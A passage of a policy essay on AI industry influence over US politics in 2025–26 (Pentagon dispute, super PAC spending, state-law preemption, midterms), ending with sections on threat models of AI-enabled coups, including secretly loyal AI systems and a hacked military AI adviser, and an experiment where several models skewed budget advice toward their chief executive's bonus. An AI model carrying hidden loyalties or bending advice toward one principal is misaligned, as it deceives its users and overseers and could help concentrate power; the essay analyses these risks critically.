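That only works if the company can survive refusing. Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full set of orders stood, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. It has come through well so far. Its November share offering raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised that way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended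 on defence work might have given in or failed. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief supporting a rehearing, in which seventeen former officials argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

The two arguments conflict less than the people making them suggest. An elected government can reject Anthropic's terms and buy from OpenAI, and Anthropic can refuse to sell on the government's terms. Neither argument justifies Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every business that also works for the military. They do conflict if the government tries to compel a supplier, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. I can imagine supporting that in a war of survival with only one possible supplier, but Hegseth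 told Amodei he had plenty of others when he made the threat.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) suggests that the government could avoid suppliers' conditions altogether by using open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters, so no company could later withdraw them. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, so the Pentagon would probably give up some capability. Using them would solve most of Wei and Shu's problem, but it would also mean that no supplier could refuse the government.

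## Campaign money, appointments and the rules for AI

Congress has not passed a law on military AI, which could settle much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, or a national standard to replace the growing number of state AI laws. AI companies and their investors put more than $100 million into the 2026 elections, which decided who would write any such laws, and they backed opposing sides. Critics say this money leads to jobs and meetings in Washington, which then lead to rules that suit the donors. Public filings and news reports document the money, the meetings and the rules fairly well, but the links between them are mostly inferred.

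### The money

Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election, and about $250 million of it went to America PAC, a super PAC he had formed for the purpose (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The Federal Election Commission's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) puts America PAC's direct spending for or against candidates at $173.7 million. The PAC spent more than $50 million on giveaways to voters, some worth $1 million.

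In 2024 the commission let campaigns work with outside groups on door-to-door canvassing, despite the general ban on coordination. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump's campaign left much of that work to groups such as America PAC and spent the money it saved on advertising. Trump credited Musk on election night, but whether Musk's money decided the result is much less certain, since Kamala Harris's campaign raised far more than Trump's and lost.

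The crypto industry built the model that AI donors later copied. Its super PAC, Fairshake, passes money to one partner committee that supports Republicans and another that supports Democrats. The three committees spent $133 million for or against candidates in 2023 and 2024. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook for AI, launched in August 2025 with the same structure. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

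Meta set up its own committees for state elections, because state legislators write most American AI laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them.

| Donor or group | 2024 election | 2026 election |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | more than $290 million | more than $445 million |
| Fairshake and its partners | $133 million | $166 million |
| Public First | not yet founded | more than $63 million |
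| Leading the Future | not yet founded | at least $54 million |
| Meta's committees | not yet founded | $65 million planned |

The 2026 totals, apart from Meta's, come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relies partly on the groups' own numbers. An independent tracker that Stan cites counts only $79 million from AI super PACs, spread over 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals may also include spending on state races and overheads. On either count, Musk alone spent several times as much as both AI networks together, but he wanted Republican victories in general, so his spending is weak evidence about AI rules.

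### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district, where the winner of the June primary was almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop him.

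A primary like this is a good place to spend money because turnout is low and all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party label. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in a 2018 paper and estimated that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's choice of candidate in a general election. They found that voters were easier to persuade in primaries and on ballot measures. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

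The group's advertisements attacked Bores for his old job at Palantir and tied him to the deportations that Palantir's software supports. Attacking him for regulating AI might have won him votes. Bores left the company in 2019 and says he did so because of its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was among the donors who paid for the advertisements. Such advertising is legal, and Bores did work at Palantir, but a voter would not have learned from the advertisements why the group opposed him.

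Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had the retiring congressman's endorsement and also campaigned on AI safety. The advertisements against Bores didn't necessarily cause his defeat, because Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The result kept an opponent of Leading the Future out of Congress, but the seat went to someone with fairly similar views.

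The group may have gained more from frightening other legislators. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop an AI bill without leaving any record of the decision, so deterrence is plausible but very hard to measure. The spending also hurt the group's fundraising. After the primary, Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation because of protests from OpenAI's employees, and the group's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, later said he wouldn't give again.

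### Gifts, posts and meetings

Technology companies and their heads also gave to causes close to Trump. *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (Dulani, 2026) reports that crypto companies gave $18 million to his 2025 inauguration. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI's Sam Altman gave $1 million each. The White House lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir as donors to its new ballroom, but doesn't give amounts. A court settlement revealed that $22 million came from Google's YouTube, which Trump had sued for suspending his account.

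An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Why US Voters of All Political Stripes Loath the Big Tech Billionaires*, describes these gifts as payments for favorable treatment. It says Apple's Tim Cook gave $1 million to the inauguration and $25 million to the ballroom and got tariff exemptions "in return". It gives no source for the ballroom figure. The main exemption, in April 2025, covered phones and computers from every manufacturer, and Trump had his own reason to avoid a sharp rise in iPhone prices before an election. Even under the wider definition of state capture, which is based on undue influence, a claim of capture would need evidence that a gift affected the decision.

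David Sacks, a venture capitalist, came closer to writing the rules himself. Trump made him the White House's adviser on AI and crypto while he kept his position at his investment firm. Like Musk, he was a special government employee subject to the conflict-of-interest law, but the law allows a waiver if the appointing official decides that someone's holdings are too small to affect his work. The White House granted him one waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI that June, after he had sold some of his investments. The New York Times later counted 449 remaining holdings with some connection to AI. White complains in *The year of technoligarchy* that Sacks rolled back regulation of industries in which he still had money.

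Sacks denied any conflict of interest and said government service had cost him money. There is no evidence that he chose a policy to benefit a particular investment, and he had held the same views on regulation for years. But a waiver is supposed to be for small financial interests, and he was shaping policy for the whole industry he invested in. In December 2025 Trump ordered him and a colleague to draft a national framework to override state AI laws.

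Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, which can only advise. Its members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The Army had gone further in June 2025, when it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The Army said they would take no part in projects from which they or their companies could profit.

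Company heads sat with national leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman wrote in The American Prospect on 30 November 2026. Tan, Griffith and Schleifer report in *Tech billionaires face tricky political waters after Democratic sweep* that Trump gave a lunch at the White House in September for Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and others, where they could press for AI without regulation. Attending such meetings is not the same as deciding policy, but consumer groups and state legislators rarely get the same access.

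Nvidia is the clearest case of access followed by a new rule. Huang lobbied for months, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Officials also had a policy argument, that China would otherwise build up its own chipmakers. By May 2026 they had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments.

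Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's directors to take him back, and they reinstated him 11 days after he left. A president helping to choose the head of the world's leading AI chipmaker is closer to government control of a company than to corporate control of the government.

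### Whether donations change policy or follow it

Politicians who receive money from an industry often vote for what it wants. The money may have changed their votes, or the industry may have given to people who already agreed with it. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations in three well-known studies.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder asked in 2003 why companies spend so little on American politics if votes are for sale. They reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress, and roughly three-quarters of the results showed that donations had no significant effect, or had the opposite effect to the one donors would want. Party, ideology and constituents explained far more of how members voted.

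For an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they expected donors. The random assignment makes this good evidence that donating helps people get access to them, though the experiment didn't measure any effect on policy.

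In 2020, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch studied very close elections, where winning is almost a matter of luck. If donations bought valuable favours, a company's shares should have risen when the candidate it supported narrowly won. They detected no effect on share prices.

This research mostly concerns ordinary contributions, often of a few thousand dollars, whereas a super PAC can spend millions to end a politician's career. The studies may therefore understate what Fairshake and Leading the Future can do. They also measure the effect of money on recorded votes better than its effect on bills that a committee chair never brings up.

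Crypto offers the strongest recent evidence that campaign money influences policy. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry, spent money on the 2024 elections. In July 2025, many Democrats joined Republicans to pass a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of the dollar. But President Trump, whose family had its own crypto business, was also promoting the law.

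The evidence that campaign money influences AI policy is weaker. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and Donalds then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries in Congress, called for federal guardrails.

### What each company asked for

Leading the Future and Public First disagree because their donors do.

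- OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to free AI companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.
- Google also asked that month for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI.
- Andreessen Horowitz wants a national law that punishes harmful uses of AI and leaves the building of models mostly alone.
- Meta objects to different rules in different states and pays for state candidates who are friendly to the industry.
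- Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. Musk himself had supported a strict California bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed.
- Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, supported California's 2025 law on AI transparency, and wants a similar federal standard.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic could have a motive, because a company with a large safety staff can follow a safety rule more cheaply than a start-up can. But most of these laws cover only the largest developers, and Utah's proposal put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. A rule that exempts small competitors is a poor way to keep them out, though it could still help Anthropic compete with other large companies.

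Anthropic's $20 million deserves the same suspicion as Andreessen's $25 million, because each donor was paying to elect people who would regulate its own industry. But the two donors wanted different rules, so each had a rival for influence over Congress.

### Preemption

Preemption means federal law or action that overrides or blocks state law. Supporters argue that AI services cross state lines and that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. A trade group counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by states in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that most of that is tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith,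 2026) reports a better argument from the group's head, Matt Schruers, who said at a December 2026 debate that some laws require websites to check users' ages while other rules restrict the data needed to do so.

Congress has no general AI law to replace the state laws, and the first proposals would only have blocked them.

In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. The 99 to 1 vote suggests that technology donors had not captured Congress on this question. The vote came after Musk's $290 million but before the AI super PACs existed.

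Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which can't repeal state laws but puts pressure on states indirectly. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to sue states over their AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws any federal broadband programme money left over once they have paid to build their networks. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws in this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state AI laws are already invalid where they conflict with federal rules.

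Lawsuits can pressure a state to change its law before any judge rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a milder one based mostly on giving people notice. The suits probably contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had asked for revisions on the day he signed the original, and legislators had already delayed it.

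In Utah, the White House stopped an AI bill from its own party. The bill, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the state senate, where the White House had told the majority leader in February 2026 that it was "unfixable". Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

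Other states went ahead with AI laws. California enacted its transparency law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although Schruers's group had asked for a veto.

The proposals in Congress became narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Within a month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

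On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum standard. If federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident, the July version would have blocked Utah from requiring a report within 15 days. The outline would let Utah's stricter rule stand and override only weaker ones. The industry would still face different rules in different states, which it wanted to avoid.

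### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Dulani points out that it has no explicit legal liability or enforcement, so a company that ignores its auditor faces bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

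The Accord alone doesn't support Dulani's conclusion that the people with the most political power are now in Silicon Valley. President Biden also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, in July 2023, without anyone needing to capture his administration. Three months later he issued an order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His Accord is not backed by any such legal duties, and his administration was working to weaken the state laws that impose them.

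Companies that disagreed about preemption could all sign the pledge because they gave up little by doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI already said they supported something close to outside audits. For a company that wanted no regulator at all, a voluntary promise was about the best result available.

### The November elections

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were an imperfect test of the donors' influence. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 seats in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to harm society more than it helps. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

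Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won. Public First supported 17, and 10 won. Leading the Future's higher win rate means less because it mostly chose safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes the strategy of giving modest sums to people who are nearly certain to win, which earns a group some goodwill and an impressive success rate.

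By White's count, crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. Most of the losing money went to Ohio, where crypto groups spent more than $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. Fairshake's network had spent about $40 million against him in 2024, when he lost. The industry spent more the second time and lost, which suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money in both years.

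Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million of AI money on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Musk put about $224 million into Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

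AI money wasn't enough to elect these candidates, but the results don't show that it hurt them, because most were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. Before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were already changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

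Public First did better that night. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who led the work on major AI bills in Colorado and California, both won House seats with its help. But some Republicans it supported lost, including Rhett Marques in Alabama, so it can't claim that voters simply chose whoever promised AI safety.

### California's billionaire tax

California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Brin gave $102 million to a committee he had founded to oppose it, while the whole campaign in favour raised $33.5 million, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). CBS News also lists Peter Thiel and Google's other founder, Larry Page, among the opponents.

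Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Only another ballot measure, not an act of the legislature, can undo the ban, as Boston 25 News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* explains. The committee that opposed the tax and supported the ban raised more than $333 million.

This was the technology donors' clearest success of the year, and it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which members of a small elite spend heavily because each has much at stake. A resident worth $10 billion would have owed $500 million, so spending $100 million to avoid the tax is rational. An ordinary voter would gain so little from the tax that an evening of canvassing for it would hardly be worthwhile. (Acemoglu supported the tax.) Ballot measures also carry no party labels, and Kalla and Broockman's research suggests that campaigns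 can change minds in such votes.

But Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's teachers' union and its Planned Parenthood affiliates also opposed the tax. A Stanford study estimated that it might raise only about $30 billion, partly because some billionaires had already left. On the same day, Californians extended a higher income tax on high earners, and voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. The money probably helped defeat a weak proposal, and it may have been essential to passing the permanent ban, which won narrowly.

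### What the new Congress plans

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many bills on AI and data centres, after a Republican Congress that passed no restrictions. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to begin with a pause on advanced AI development, and Greg Casar, the chair of the House progressives, agreed with her. More than two dozen House members from both parties belong to a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Politico reported that Trahan may move the FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes.

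Investigations will probably come sooner than laws, because a committee can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Senator Ed Markey joked that printing the subpoenas would require "new forests". Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, surveillance software, and Musk and Starlink.

Most legislation takes 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans to pass a bill. Josh Hawley, who has proposed making AI developers liable for harm, might be one. Trump could then veto the bill. He wrote recently that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

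Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes when he advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. Although the group lost most of its competitive races, it can still help block a federal safety law, because blocking one takes only a minority of senators or the president. But a deadlock wouldn't give donors the national rulebook they funded the group to secure. Without a federal law, state rules stay in force, and Democrats will have full control of six more state governments in 2027.

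## How AI could let a few people seize power

All the technology leaders in these cases needed other people. Elon Musk needed agency heads to sign the cancellations that DOGE proposed, and the donors behind the AI super PACs needed voters, many of whom rejected their candidates. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think advanced AI could remove most of this need. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, argues that a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

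Their argument is about AI that nobody has built yet. They assume it could beat the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and political strategy, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They also assume that a company could run millions of copies at once, day and night. In April 2025, they wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

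### Why a coup needs other people

Coups come in two main kinds. In a military coup, officers seize important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office gradually removes the courts, legislators and officials who can restrain him. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of an executive coup. It was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted military coup.

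Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) to explain how military coups work. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup act mainly on what they expect other soldiers to do, because they don't want to fight their own army or end up on the losing side. A government can survive for years even if its soldiers dislike it, because each soldier expects the others to defend it.

Coup plotters try to change what soldiers expect about who will win. They capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they call the generals to a meeting, tell them that everyone has already agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects. If nobody does, each general has a new reason to think the coup has won. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest this way, even when most soldiers prefer the old government, because soldiers can't safely ask one another what they think.

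Rulers also need civilians to keep the country working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had the weapons but eventually gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

A small calculation shows why the number of people is important. Suppose a coup fails if any person it needs refuses to take part, and each person refuses with a probability of 5 percent, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone complies is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each person:

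- With 100 people, 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, or 0.6 percent.
- With 10 people, 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60, or 60 percent.

A plotter who could replace 90 of his 100 helpers with obedient machines would be about a hundred times more likely to succeed, even though the remaining ten people would be no more willing to help.

Treating the refusals as independent is a simplification, and a large one if Singh is right. Soldiers watch each other, so one visible refusal can lead to many, and apparent agreement can discourage people who would otherwise have refused. Leaders can also remove people who refuse, as happened to the two security officials who tried to keep DOGE out of USAID.

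Copies of a single AI model are even less independent. If one copy would obey an order, the others probably would too. So if a model has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that a hundred copies all comply is close to 95 percent. This could also work against a plotter, because if developers had trained the model to refuse to help with a coup, every copy would refuse.

### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

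The most direct way to do without human helpers is to run an institution with AI systems that obey the person at the top. Forethought calls this "singular loyalty".

AI could let a few people seize power even if no one had planned a coup. An army might automate because a rival army is doing so, or a ministry might do it to save money. Someone then has to decide whose orders the AI systems follow. The head of the institution has legal authority and an ordinary reason to want obedient staff, so he asks for systems that follow his instructions. Forethought expects pressure for the systems to obey the law as well. But the law and his orders can conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is.

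In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. This causes no trouble until the head of state gives an illegal order. Davidson adds that programming military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief might be entirely legal in the United States today.

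A head of state could also gain a lot of power without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes, permits and old speeding fines while leaving his supporters alone. The AI workers would also replace officials who now delay a bad order, refuse it or tell a reporter. Automating an electoral commission would be especially dangerous, because part of its staff's job is to restrain the leader.

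Voters could lose more power if governments stop relying on their taxes. Political scientists describe a "resource curse" in which governments funded by oil revenue become less answerable to citizens. Forethought suggests that the same might happen to a government funded by taxes from a few AI companies.

Some of this requires no advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares government AI systems under different kinds of regime and looks for features that help authoritarian rule, such as combining large amounts of personal data, relying too heavily on automation and leaving gaps in oversight. It finds them regardless of the political system, and they don't depend on the AI being accurate or advanced. ICE's Palantir tools combine data in this way, but a human officer still has to go to a person's address and can refuse to do so.

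The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI could replace soldiers, which would require machines that can fight, guard buildings and control crowds on their own. Forethought answers that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of it, so a partly automated army might be enough. That seems right for seizing a capital, but governing afterwards would take much more automation or many willing people.

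### Secret loyalties

If an AI workforce is openly loyal to someone plotting to seize power, other people can see whose orders it follows and object. The plotter could avoid this by using AI systems with a secret loyalty, which would serve their customers normally while advancing the plotter's interests without the customers' knowledge.

Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely person to attempt this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try. Today it would be very hard. Altering a major model in this way would take a lot of skilled work and colleagues would probably notice, so the company's engineers are a safeguard. If AI systems took over most of the engineering and obeyed the chief executive, he could have them build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would help to build the one after. Eventually the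 company would sell those models to the government and the army.

The plotter wouldn't need to control all of the army's AI systems. Davidson points out that if a tenth were secretly loyal to the plotter, and the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the loyal tenth could win. Singh's logic applies here too, with the inactive systems in the place of hesitant soldiers.

The plan has many steps, and several could fail. The hidden disposition would have to last through years of retraining. Customers who used models from several companies could have them check each other's work. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that current models lack the intelligence, awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations, but think models may gain these abilities soon.

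### Exclusive access to the strongest models

A person could also gain a decisive advantage by having much better AI than everyone else, even if no government had put AI in charge of anything important. If all sides had equally good systems, each could use them to watch and oppose the others.

Forethought gives three reasons why there may be fewer leading developers in future. Training the best models is becoming more expensive, and one estimate puts the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Whichever company first automates AI research might improve its models so quickly that the others can't catch up. Or a government might merge the companies into one national project, as a US congressional commission has recommended.

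Companies could also restrict access among their own employees. Today a company's employees can use its newest models, and the public gets more restricted versions some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer people use them, but a chief executive or a president can probably insist on an exception for himself.

The restricted releases of 2026 show how this can begin. Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for the public because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. It gave access first to its own staff and a few customers, then to partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. The partners were to use the model to repair important software before attackers had a model as capable. In June, the government's brief export controls also narrowed access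 to two newer Anthropic models.

Anthropic's decision was sensible, and it resembles Forethought's earlier recommendation to give hacking abilities first to the people who protect critical systems. But a private company chose whose systems to protect first, under rules it wrote itself. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a company was holding back a model for safety or to give itself an advantage, since in either case they would see a short list of approved users.

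A lead of a few months over competitors matters little if the next few months bring modest progress. Forethought is worried about a later period, when AI does most AI research and a few months could make an enormous difference. It describes several ways to turn such a lead into political power:

- A president could get better advice than his opponents on winning elections, forming alliances and finding gaps in the constitution.
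- Someone with far superior hacking ability could disable some of an army's autonomous weapons and take control of others.
- A company could openly build factories for civilian robots, then convert them to make weapons when the government tried to break it up.

The factory scenario is the hardest to believe, because it requires a government to watch one company build a huge industrial base and take no precautions until it is too late. The scenario in which a leader gains an advantage from AI political advice is the easiest to believe, because the leader would break no law by using it and might not think of it as preparation for a coup. But nobody knows how much better than a good human strategist AI can become at politics, where much depends on luck and other people's decisions.

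### A company head, a head of state and a general

These three start with different advantages.

| | Company head | Head of state | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | The best models, and control over how staff train them | Legal authority over soldiers and officials | Troops and weapons |
| Lacks | An army, and any legal claim to rule | Direct control of the leading models, unless the state runs the project | Legal authority to govern, and often the support of other commanders |
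| Likeliest route | Secret loyalties in systems sold to the state | AI officials and soldiers that openly obey him | Military AI that answers to too few people |
| Who could stop it | Employees, auditors, competitors and government customers | Courts, legislators, voters and AI suppliers | Other officers and the civilian government |

The head of state would need to gain the least additional power. He could do much of the work openly and some of it legally, and leaders have carried out executive coups without AI. Davidson thinks mature democracies are fairly secure against military coups but much less secure against executive ones, and he cites Hungary, where a government removed checks on itself one at a time.

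The company head depends on much more advanced technology and on government customers failing to notice what they are buying. But he may face fewer checks inside his own organisation than a president does. A founder who controls most of the votes, as Musk does at SpaceX, doesn't have to persuade a board.

Singh's theory is most directly useful to a general. In another Forethought scenario, most of an army's officers take advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells all the others at the same moment that the coup already has broad support. This works better than the radio broadcasts once used for the same purpose, because each officer hears the news privately from a source he trusts. The scenario requires no robots, only one popular product and a serious security failure, so it may be the most realistic of them all.

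Two of these people could also cooperate, with a president supplying the legal authority and a company head supplying the models. Either could still refuse or betray the other, but depending on one person is a much weaker restraint than depending on thousands.

### Do current models take sides?

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether AI models already favour the person they report to, or the company that made them, when nobody has asked them to.

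*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight AI models as spending advisers to a fictional company. Each model was told that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million, and then recommended how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. In half the trials, the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000. In the other half, it was on course to miss by $30,000, and cutting the spending would win the chief executive his bonus. All the models were told to be objective and to consider long-term value. Two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. There were 5,757 usable trials.

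When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the budget, compared with 3.5 percent for models reporting to the board and 4.3 percent for those reporting to the auditor. Some of this may be reasonable caution in a company about to miss its target, so the effect of loyalty is the difference between the groups. The difference between the chief executive and auditor groups is 3.8 percentage points.

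That difference is small, and the evidence for it is not very firm. If the reporting line made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 6.5 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent. It falls below 5 percent when So and Imas compare the chief executive's advisers with the other two groups combined. The bonus also had no detectable effect on a decision about buying equipment, which couldn't affect the income target.

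A follow-up with four models is more convincing. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus would go to the model's own boss, but 4.2 points when it would go to another executive at the same company. The company's interests were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

In another follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value the cut would destroy. The gap between the chief executive's advisers and the auditor's grew to 7.8 points, but mainly because the auditor's advisers became more reluctant to cut. They also excluded one model after seeing its unusual results. Including that model reduces the gap to 4.2 points.

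Five of the eight models in the main experiment cut significantly more when their chief executive's bonus was at stake. The models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. These figures don't measure how common the tendency is, because So and Imas chose the models after pilot tests, partly to include some they expected to respond strongly and some they didn't. Most of the models were also small, or old by the time of publication, and the experiment covers only one kind of business decision.

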